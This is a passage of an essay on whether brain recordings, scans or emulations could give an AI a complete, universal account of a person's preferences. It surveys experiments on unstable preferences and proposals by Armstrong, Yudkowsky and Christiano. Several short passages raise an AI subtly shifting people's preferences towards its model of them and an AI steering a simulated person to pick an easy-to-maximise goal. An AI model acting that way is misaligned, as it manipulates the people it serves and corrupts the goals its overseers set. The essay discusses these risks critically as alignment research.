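If a unit of A adds 3 spikes a second to a neuron's firing rate and a unit of B adds 1.5, then A is worth twice as much as B, as measured by that neuron. The neuron's overall scale cancels out because both figures come from it. Across 52 neurons, the relative values measured while the offers came in sequence matched those implied by the monkeys' choices when the offers appeared together, but were lower than those implied by their choices in sequence.

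Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neurons' activity implies one unit of A is worth 2 units of B, while the monkey's choices between offers shown in sequence imply 2.5. Offered one unit of A and 2.2 units of B in sequence, the monkey would usually take A, although its neurons assign B a higher value. An AI that copied the monkey's choices would repeat this mistake, whereas one that read its neurons would give it B. If this interpretation is right, a probe can sometimes reveal the monkey's values more accurately than its behaviour does. Shi and colleagues cite another example from earlier recordings, in which monkeys tend to repeat their previous choice but the neurons that encode the offers show no matching change in value.

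The neural measure is not fully independent of the choices, because researchers identify value neurons partly by how well their activity tracks choices. When the monkeys saw both juices at once, their choices also gave the same exchange rate as the neurons, so an AI could have found the right rate from those choices without electrodes. The recordings did help to show which set of choices to trust.

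The links between neurons and biases were also weak. Across sessions, the bias towards the second offer correlated with two neural measures at only about 0.1 to 0.3. One of those measures should have shown the bias on average, but its average was close to zero, and the researchers could not explain why. They also say that their account of which neurons handle which stage of a decision needs further confirmation. The extra preference for A might have benefited the monkeys overall if avoiding it would have taken more effort than the lost juice was worth.

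Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that no neurons or brain regions are dedicated to encoding value, even though the activity of many neurons varies with value in particular tasks. This contradicts the assumption behind the whole approach. If they are right, a mismatch between neural activity and a choice does not show that the choice was the mistake.

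Applying the method to Nora would also require recording from single neurons. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly, so their signals would partly cancel out in a scan. The monkey recordings provided an exchange rate between two juices, but an AI would need such rates for everything it could affect.

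## Preferences that a person has not yet formed

The monkeys in the juice experiment chose between the same two juices hundreds of times a session, so they had plenty of chances to settle on an exchange rate. An AI with wide powers would need exchange rates between things Nora has never compared. Whether a scanner could find them depends on why she has never stated a preference.

A person may have a preference that she keeps to herself, or one that she has not noticed, such as a desire for company at tea. Either kind is already in her brain, and a good enough probe could find it.

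If Nora has never compared good tea in a chipped cup with stale tea in a fine one, her brain may hold no ranking of the two. She would still choose the good tea, however anyone phrased the question. A probe could predict that choice by measuring how much she cares about taste and about crockery, even if there is no ranking to find.

Other preferences would come out differently depending on how they formed. Nora's choice between wild tea plants on an empty Earth and tea gardens with people in them may be one of these. An AI with perfect knowledge of her brain might predict her answer to every version of the question, but if the answers conflict, none of them is the preference she had all along. The claim about perfect scanners rests mainly on these cases, so it matters how common they are. Psychologists have looked for them by asking people the same question in two ways.

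### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which 261 male students considered pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a smaller chance of a large one. The students chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did so every time they chose the safer bet.

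One student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards, saw the same two bets repeatedly. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points and 25 in 36 to lose 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 to win 400 and one in 36 to lose 100. On average they pay almost the same:

A: (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

B: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 points.

He chose B all three times, but he priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 each time. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because he was consistent within each task.

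Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. If they adjust too little, bet A's 1,600-point prize leads them to give it a high price. Choosing between two bets doesn't require a starting figure, so the chance of winning can have more influence.

The effect has held up well. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by the same researchers, reports it again among gamblers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain it away in 1979 and could not. When researchers point out the inconsistency and let people change either answer, most keep both.

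This is a problem for value decoders, which researchers often train on auction bids. A decoder trained on the student's prices would probably predict that he wanted A, while one trained on his choices would probably predict that he wanted B. Both could be accurate, and better scanning would not show which one an AI should use.

### Prices that start from arbitrary digits

The price a person is willing to pay may also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the product. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the rules rewarded honesty. The table compares the average prices stated by students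 whose digits were in the lowest and highest fifths.

| Product | Lowest fifth of digits | Highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The ranking of similar products hardly varied. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

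Ariely and colleagues propose that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they happen to be asked first whether they would pay $25 for the average bottle, and they say yes, they have to value the rare bottle at more than $25. Later answers fit the first one, creating what Ariely and colleagues call "an illusion of order". A brain scan taken after that first answer might show stable, sensible values for both wines, with no sign that a different first price would have produced different values.

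To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know enough about the products, the researchers played 132 people, mostly students, an unpleasant 30-second tone. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to listen to tones of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, although both had just heard what they were pricing.

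Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result with products. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, cites a 2012 attempt by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In Amsterdam, 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Students whose rolls were in the top fifth asked for only 7% more than those in the bottom fifth, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the evidence on preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects in classic tests of numerical judgement.

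*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. However, the effect seemed to shrink or vanish when the starting number was random or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Both were true of the experiment with the social security digits, so its threefold differences are probably not typical. The preference reversals are better evidence that people construct some of their preferences on the spot.

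### Defending a choice one did not make

In a 2010 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they get something other than what they chose. They asked 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket to taste two jams or smell two teas and say which they preferred. The researchers then offered what they said was another sample of the preferred one and asked the shoppers why they had chosen it. The jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half, so the researchers could turn a jar over and serve the rejected product instead. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

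The shoppers may still have had a preference while tasting, then forgotten the flavour or trusted the person holding the jar. A later experiment by the same group gives more direct evidence about how preferences form. People who had been misled about which of two faces they had found more attractive tended to favour the face they had originally rejected when they chose again. If Nora's preferences can shift because of what she believes she chose, an AI that misreports her preferences to her could change them.

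### Where preferences are stable

People do have some stable preferences. In the brain-scanning studies, volunteers repeated most of their choices between consumer goods and usually chose the snack they rated higher. Nora has drunk thousands of cups of tea and coffee, so if she prefers tea, a clever question is unlikely to change that.

Rankings are less secure when people have little to compare an option with. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, probably because they had no idea whether 1,000 jobs was a lot, while those who saw them side by side favoured the second. Two studies from the 1990s also found that people offered to pay more for public goods when an opening question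 contained a higher figure. Public goods are closer than jam to what a universal target would have to cover.

### When no ranking forms

Nora might also think about a choice for weeks and still not be able to rank the options. The von Neumann and Morgenstern method assumes that this never happens. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out what remains of utility theory without that assumption, which he considered perhaps the most questionable of its axioms.

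Suppose Nora has two job offers, one at a tea garden in Assam and one near her sister Ruth. On a scale of 0 to 10, the Assam job rates 8 for work and 3 for family life, and the job near Ruth rates 3 and 8. Nora can't give work an exact weight, only a range from 0.4 to 0.6, with family getting the rest. She then learns that the Assam job could come with a better contract, which would raise its work rating to 8.5.

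| Job | Work weighted 0.4 | Work weighted 0.5 | Work weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Assam, better contract | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| Near Ruth | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Suppose Nora prefers one job to another only if it scores higher at every weight in her range. She then prefers the improved Assam contract to the original, but doesn't rank either against the job near Ruth. This differs from thinking the original Assam job and the job near Ruth are equally good, because then any improvement to the Assam job would make her prefer it.

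Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, a utility function still exists that agrees with every ranking the person does have. Weighting work at 0.5 gives such a function for Nora. But it also places the better Assam contract above the job near Ruth, 5.75 to 5.5, though she hasn't ranked the two. A weight of 0.45 fits her actual rankings just as well and puts the job near Ruth first. An AI that maximised either function would send her to one of the jobs as if she had decided.

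Most value decoders would hide this problem because they give each option a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or ranked, so the output cannot represent a missing ranking. An AI could look for gaps by improving one option slightly and checking whether Nora's choice changed. However, noise would make a near tie look much like a missing ranking, and the repeated questions might lead her to form the preference that the AI was testing for.

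Incomplete preferences can lead a person through a series of swaps to something she likes less than what she started with. Suppose Nora holds the better Assam contract and swaps it for the job near Ruth, which she doesn't consider worse. Later she swaps that job for the original Assam contract, which she doesn't consider worse than the job but definitely likes less than the better contract. Some argue from such cases that incomplete preferences are a defect that people should repair. But Nora can avoid this outcome without completing her preferences, by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse than that.

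### Options on a par

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that some missing rankings reflect the options themselves. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that choices can be hard because two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She rejects the idea that choices are hard because people lack information or a common unit for measuring the options.

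Her main evidence is the small-improvement test, which Nora's job offers illustrate. In a 2002 paper, she applied it to a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A person may find that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first one, but still not better than the coffee, so the coffee and the first jasmine weren't equal. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the case either, since the person has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste to her. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that the usual three relations of more, less and equal work for lengths and weights but not for values.

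Other philosophers accept the test but explain its result differently. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so in some cases it is indeterminate whether one option is better. On his account there is no fourth relation. A brain scan probably could not settle which account is right, because both predict that Nora will fail to rank the jobs.

These explanations of hard choices lead to different advice for an AI, however. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that if options are incomparable, or if the difficulty comes from uncertainty or vagueness, nothing about the options makes it wrong to pick at random. If they are on a par, she thinks, how they compare never makes it acceptable to flip a coin. In her view, a machine should recognise such a choice as hard and bring in a person.

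Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang presented her criticism of current AI design at Oxford in February 2025. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the project she leads, with a British government grant, to design systems that handle hard choices. Chang argues that asking a person does more than gather information, because people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. If she is right, Nora makes the job near Ruth the better one for her by committing to it, and a scanner could not do that for her even if it predicted her commitment perfectly.

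Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons can still accept the practical advice, since asking Nora leaves the decision with her. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that Chang misdescribes AI, because deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities. They do process information this way, but they may still have to produce one score at the end.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI would decide which choices to refer to Nora and how to describe them. If her answer depends on the description, the AI would influence the result even though she makes the decision. There might also be far too many hard choices to refer them all to her.

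### Counting the outcomes

The number of possible outcomes suggests a quick argument that complete preferences can't exist in a brain. Suppose outcomes differ in only 50 features, each either present or absent. There are then 2⁵⁰ outcomes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If N stands for that number, picking out one ranking from all the possible ones takes

log₂(N!) ≈ N × (log₂ N − 1.44) ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits.

The human brain has an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. A 2015 study of rat brain tissue estimated that each synapse can store about 4.7 bits. At that rate, a person's synapses would hold between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, and even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the ranking requires. Fifty features is also very few for an AI that could affect farming, families and the climate.

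But the calculation assumes an arbitrary ranking, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. A rule can rank all the outcomes with very little storage. Give each feature a weight and let

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. With 20 bits for each weight, the whole rule takes 1,000 bits. Adding a separate weight for every pair of features, so that tea and company can be worth more together than apart, brings the total to 25,500 bits, about three kilobytes.

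The count of 10¹⁵ outcomes shows that people don't store their preferences as a list, but those preferences could still be complete, because a short rule could rank every outcome. If anything, this makes brain reading more plausible, since a rule with a few thousand weights would be far easier to find than a list that long. The auction experiment with pairs of goods is mildly encouraging, because a short formula accounted for most of the variation in bids.

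Any gaps in Nora's preferences have to come from the rules that generate them. Those rules may assign no definite weight to something she has never encountered, such as a perfect simulation of Ruth. Some of them may also conflict, so that the wording of a question determines which one she applies, as seems to happen when people price bets and choose between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that alignment researchers should stop treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value. An AI that looked for the rules behind Nora's preferences might do better than one that collected the preferences themselves, but it would still need a way to proceed where the rules conflict or give no answer.

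### Building a utility function from fragments

In Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers the first three problems relatively easy and the last one hard. His example of an underdefined value involves an elected leader who starts to act like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results, but this case has features of both, and they may have no preference about it until they decide which it resembles.

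Armstrong doesn't expect to find a complete utility function in anyone's head, so he wants to build one from *partial preferences*. Each of these compares outcomes within a small mental model that leaves out the rest of the world. For example, someone going to the cinema might prefer to take a friend. Their model contains the film, themselves and the friend, but little else.

Armstrong's proposal gives brain data perhaps the clearest role of any proposal for using it. He looks for preferences in people's mental models, which are in the brain, because behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. He suggests that a far better successor to fMRI might read these models directly. Until then, an AI could rely on what people say when they are likely to be honest. It would ask only short hypothetical questions that keep people close to their ordinary state of mind,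 because longer questioning can create new preferences.

The AI would then group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover every possible outcome. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Next it would weight each extended preference by how strongly the person holds it and add them up:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

A different formula combines preferences about what sort of person to be, so that the result doesn't go too far against any one of them. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

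Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to be stable. He thinks agents without one lose value needlessly and face pressure to adopt one, so deliberately constructing a good one is safer than letting values drift. The job example slightly weakens this argument, because Nora could avoid the losing trades just by remembering her earlier options.

The main objection is that whoever designs the procedure decides much of the result. Suppose Nora's preference for company has a weight of 3 and her preference for quiet has a weight of 4. Ruth can come to tea only if she brings her noisy children, so the weights favour tea alone. But Nora also wishes she were more sociable. If the designer lets this wish raise the weight on company by 20%, to 3.6, the result is still tea alone, but if the designer allows 50%, the weight becomes 4.5 and Ruth comes. There may be nothing in Nora's brain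 that specifies which percentage is right. She might have a view about how much such wishes should count, but the procedure would then need a weight for that view too.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple invented agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. It produces a single utility function, but working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine the partial preferences. Two reasonable methods could give the same agent different functions. One reader of Armstrong's proposal observed that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Another reader doubted that machine learning could extend a person's preferences. He values conscious experiences that are good for whoever has them, but he doesn't know how to tell which physical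 systems have such experiences, and he considers that a problem for philosophy.

Armstrong accepts that his procedure contains somewhat arbitrary choices. He is aiming for an adequate result and doesn't think a single correct one exists. For example, most people strongly prefer that nobody kill everyone, so he expects any sensible weighting of preferences to rule that out. He also advises against moving into futures so strange that moral categories break down, because people's preferences are least defined there. This is a reasonable answer for catastrophes, but a much weaker one for choices between tolerable futures, where preferences conflict less sharply and the designer's percentages could determine which future people get.

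Nora might also reject the finished function. Armstrong expects that people who hear from a machine what they really prefer will almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in building the function. He also raises the possibility that, if the function seemed safe enough, its designers might want the AI to shift people's preferences subtly towards it. The AI would then be changing Nora's preferences to match its model of her.

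## Simulating a brain, or copying the process that forms its values

Armstrong's designers would fill the gaps in Nora's preferences with rules of their own, but her brain might fill them better. A pocket calculator does not store the answer to 4,817 × 263, but its circuits can compute it. Similarly, Nora may have no view about wild tea plants on an empty Earth, but her brain contains whatever would produce one if she thought about it. A perfect scan would capture that machinery, so the AI would not need to find a stored preference. This is the best argument that a perfect scanner could supply a universal optimisation target.

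Some researchers would use this machinery by simulating a person's brain and letting the simulated person work out the answers. Others would study how brains come to value things, then build an AI that acquires values in a similar way.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky therefore says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, meaning that Fred would choose it if he knew the facts.

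Yudkowsky's AI might start with a complete readout of Fred's brain, but it would still need a procedure for turning the readout into a volition. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic, and warns that the name guarantees nothing about what the procedure does. Someone could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI looks inside his mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Brain data is useful here because Fred's account of his motives is false. But the AI also has to favor one of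 his desires over another, and the readout alone doesn't establish that it should.

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they were offered one but complain if they weren't. If spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down.

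The full proposal extrapolates what everyone would want and looks for agreement. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay, and decided that they might not belong in the starting procedure, which he wanted mainly to work out what better procedure people would choose.

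### A target defined by a simulated person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function over possible worlds:

U(*w*) = how good I would judge world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano (2012) specified such a process precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, his proposal calls for a mathematical model of one person's brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function this process produces. The function could cover every outcome, including ones the person had never considered before the simulation began.

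The AI would not have to run the simulation. The trillion-trillionth digit of pi is well defined even if nobody computes it, and an AI could similarly treat the simulated person's conclusion as a fixed but unknown fact and estimate it. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objected that such an AI would only report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful. One contributor replied that a rough estimate would do, since people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow. That is a reasonable answer for short reflections, but a guess about what someone would think after several centuries could be badly wrong.

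Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. One worry raised in discussion was that the AI might influence its own goal. If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI will do, the AI could gain by behaving in ways that lead the person to choose a function that is easy to maximise. A possible safeguard is to have the simulated person ignore the AI altogether, at least at first.

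### One question, several answers

Suppose the AI asks a simulated Nora to choose between a million years of wild tea plants without people and a thousand years of tea gardens with people. A crude model shows how the set-up could change her answer. One number represents her leaning, positive for the wild plants and negative for the gardens. She hears an argument of strength 6 for the wild plants and an argument of strength 10 for the gardens. In the first three rows of the table, she gives half weight to any argument against her current leaning.

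| Starting leaning | Order of arguments | Weight on opposing arguments | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wild plants, then gardens | Half | +6 | +1, wild plants |
| 0 | Gardens, then wild plants | Half | −10 | −7, gardens |
| +3 | Gardens, then wild plants | Half | −2 | +1, wild plants |
| 0 | Wild plants, then gardens | Full | +6 | −4, gardens |
| +3 | Gardens, then wild plants | Full | −7 | −1, gardens |

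The starting state matters because a scan captures a single moment. The Nora who starts at +3 might have been scanned just after a walk in the hills. The designers could average scans from many days, but they would still have to decide whether to include the Nora of ten years ago.

Swapping the order of the arguments changes the answer in the first two rows. A calculator gives the same product for 263 × 4,817 as for 4,817 × 263, but people's answers may depend on the order.

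The length of reflection matters too. In two of the five rows, Nora would give the opposite answer if the simulation stopped after one argument. Real questions have no final argument, so the designers need a stopping rule. They might stop once she has gone ten years without changing her mind, but a different rule could stop the simulation while she holds the opposite view.

They also have to decide what counts as an improvement in her thinking. In the last two rows, Nora gives opposing arguments their full weight and chooses the gardens from either starting point. This greater stability is encouraging if giving those arguments less weight was a bias, but doing so can also protect someone from being talked out of their convictions by a clever speaker. Making Nora more compassionate might push her towards one answer, and making her more detached towards the other.

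Simulating the whole person also reproduces faults, such as the habit of competing for status, that would distort the simulated person's conclusions. *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* makes this criticism of Christiano's approach and defends an alternative that follows only correct reasoning from the standards people implicitly use when they reflect. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes the result as the utility function that the brain's decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of value. A reader asked how anyone could determine which distortions were unrelated. If Nora's loyalty to Ruth affects her answer, for example, the designers have to decide whether the loyalty is a distortion or one of her values.

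Another choice is whether the simulated person has company. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate who someone would become alone in a padded cell, because people normally develop their views with others. The simulation would then need to include Ruth as well, and perhaps many more people.

### Whether the routes converge

These choices would matter little if every reasonable set-up led to the same answer. There is some reason to hope they would, since mistakes about facts should disappear as the simulated person learns more, and people with similar brains may respond similarly to the same evidence. But facts alone don't determine how much to value wild nature relative to human company. A chance friendship or a book read at the right age can shape someone's values for decades, and similar accidents could shape the values of a simulated person.

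Yudkowsky left open whether different satisfactory starting definitions would all lead to nearly the same result or settle into different results, each stable by its own standards. He suggested that the extrapolation could survey the possibilities and look for one that stood out as best, but that survey would itself need a starting definition.

Asking the simulated person whether she approves of the procedure doesn't solve this problem, because a procedure that turned Nora into a fanatic would probably also make her grateful for it. Agreement among the simulated Noras wouldn't be enough by itself either. They might all agree only because they had all accepted the same seductive idea, and the real Nora might still be horrified by the result.

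If the routes diverge, the AI could act only on the judgements that nearly all of them share. Like Armstrong's method, this would probably rule out killing everyone, but the AI would have no ranking wherever the simulated Noras disagreed. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open there until people have decided. That may be a sensible way to run an AI, but it gives up on a universal target. The designers could instead choose one route, or pick a voting rule and let the different Noras vote. Either would produce a complete ranking, but the ranking would depend partly on the designers' choices. The machinery argument therefore refutes the claim only if the routes converge, and nobody has been able to test whether they do.

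An answer could also be too strange for the real Nora to accept. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves turn out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He would have the AI stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but not fill their lives with it, because he trusts a distant self's warnings more than its instructions.

### How near brain emulation is

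Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, from a simulation, which may match only the outputs. In an interview for the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, project lead Max Schons says that large language models are brain simulators in a sense. A language model trained on Nora's diary would be a simulation. It might copy her style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A good imitation of Nora's usual opinions is not enough to answer questions about a million years of tea plants, which go far beyond any diary.

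The table shows how far researchers had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About 300 | About ten complete diagrams | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Mostly cover particular circuits |
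| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | Cortical circuits, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Large test runs with simplified neurons |

In 2026, Envisioning's *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)* reported that Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The model had 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the body produced several natural behaviours. The company plans to model a mouse brain next. This is progress, but flies share many behaviours, so a model can move like a fly without making the choices a particular fly would make.

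A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much of what determines how they affect each other. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the detailed diagrams, show little about the chemicals that neurons release, the receptors that detect them or the channels that control firing. Models also mostly omit the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers don't yet know how much of this detail an emulation needs. They have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades, but still haven't emulated the worm faithfully, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment.

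In the 2026 assessment, the critical uncertainty is learning. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not reflect for an afternoon, let alone for centuries. To let it learn, researchers would need to know the rules by which connections change over hours and days. They can't watch these changes happen, because the methods that show individual connections in detail destroy the tissue.

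An emulation with slightly wrong rules might still be coherent. According to the assessment, the errors would probably act more like long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person whose learning, emotions and personality have changed. For indirect normativity, this could be worse than an obvious failure, because the simulated Nora might give thoughtful, articulate answers that the real Nora would never have reached.

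Cost is another obstacle. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, although AI is rapidly reducing this work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse wiring diagram and $100 billion for a human one. According to the 2026 assessment, a newer method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show finer detail, might cut the cost of scanning a human brain to around $4 billion.

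The scan also requires a dead brain, which technicians preserve and usually cut into thin slices, so Nora could not check her emulation's answers. The assessment concludes that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that even with such AI it would probably take at least another year. Developers therefore can't rely on an emulation to supply the first such AI's goals, though they could still define those goals as whatever an emulation would conclude.

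### Looking for the brain's reward function

The alternative is to copy the process by which people acquire values, without reading those values from anyone's brain. In machine learning, a *loss function* measures the errors that training reduces, and a *reward function* scores outcomes so that training can make high-scoring ones more common. If brains learn in a similar way, evolution supplied their versions of these functions, which may be much simpler than the values people end up with. Researchers might be able to find these functions and give them to an AI.

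In a standard model of reward learning, the brain keeps an estimate of how good each situation is and corrects it whenever events turn out better or worse than expected:

surprise = reward now + value expected next − value expected before

new value = old value + learning rate × surprise.

Suppose company gives Nora an innate reward of 10, and her learning rate is 0.5. Whenever she puts the kettle on, Ruth comes round, and nothing else of value follows. Over the first three visits, the value Nora learns to place on putting the kettle on rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If nobody ever came, it would stay at 0. Her reward function is the same in both cases, but she comes to value putting the kettle on only if it brings company.

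Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function (the learned estimates in this model). By that definition, a list of innate rewards would only help explain how Nora came to have her values, and would not include the values themselves.

Finding the innate rewards would also be difficult. Dopamine neurons appear to signal something like the surprise in the formula. A surprise of 5 could mean Nora has received a reward worth 5, or that she has heard news that makes her prospects better by 5. To tell these apart, researchers would have to trace the inputs to the dopamine system. Some come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which monitor bodily needs, but others come from the cortex and can reflect what a person has learned. For example, a photograph of a snake is much less frightening to someone who knows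 it is only a photograph. So even a complete list of innate rewards would not describe everything an adult's brain treats as rewarding.

### Millidge's account of learned values

Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, has proposed an account of human values that gives these learned ideas a central role, though he says much of it is speculative. In his account, strong innate rewards guide people when they are hungry or in danger. Once their basic needs are met, such rewards become rare, and people rely more on ideas about what they should do.

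People get most of these ideas from their culture. In Millidge's account, the cortex learns concepts such as fairness by predicting what people will say and do, much as a language model does. Praise and blame then attach reward to the concepts, and the reward spreads to related ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fair trade" is worth 10 to Nora and her brain treats "organic" as 20% similar, so "organic" is worth 2. If she keeps hearing the two terms together until the similarity reaches 70%, "organic" will be worth 7, even though nobody has given her a reason to care about it. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way.

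This account would explain why people's values conflict and change. It also supports part of the claim about brain reading, because it includes no place in the brain where a fixed utility function could be stored. Millidge is still fairly hopeful about AI. He thinks a language model trained on human writing should form similar concepts of fairness and kindness, because it learns from similar material. Developers then have to make the AI pursue those concepts, which he considers the most uncertain step, and keep them intact as the AI optimises for them, but they don't have to give it hunger or jealousy. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the innate reward circuits are the important thing to study.

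If Millidge is right, developers may need very little data from brains. Neuroscience would help explain why training on human writing might work, but the AI would learn mostly from the writing. Its concepts would not match Nora's exactly, but Ruth's don't match Nora's exactly either. Millidge argues that if any small mismatch led to disaster, alignment would be practically impossible, so the important question is how much mismatch people could survive.

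### Baker's case for neuroscience

Garrett Baker gives neuroscience a larger role in his 2024 post *Neuroscience and Alignment*, which compares three ways to make powerful AI safe: giving it good values, making it accept correction, and controlling it whatever its values are. He prefers the first because the human brain is a working example. Researchers could study human values in the brain, or more likely whatever generates them, and test their theories by experiment. He expects this to require less philosophy than designing an AI that accepts correction, and thinks existing AI systems could already help.

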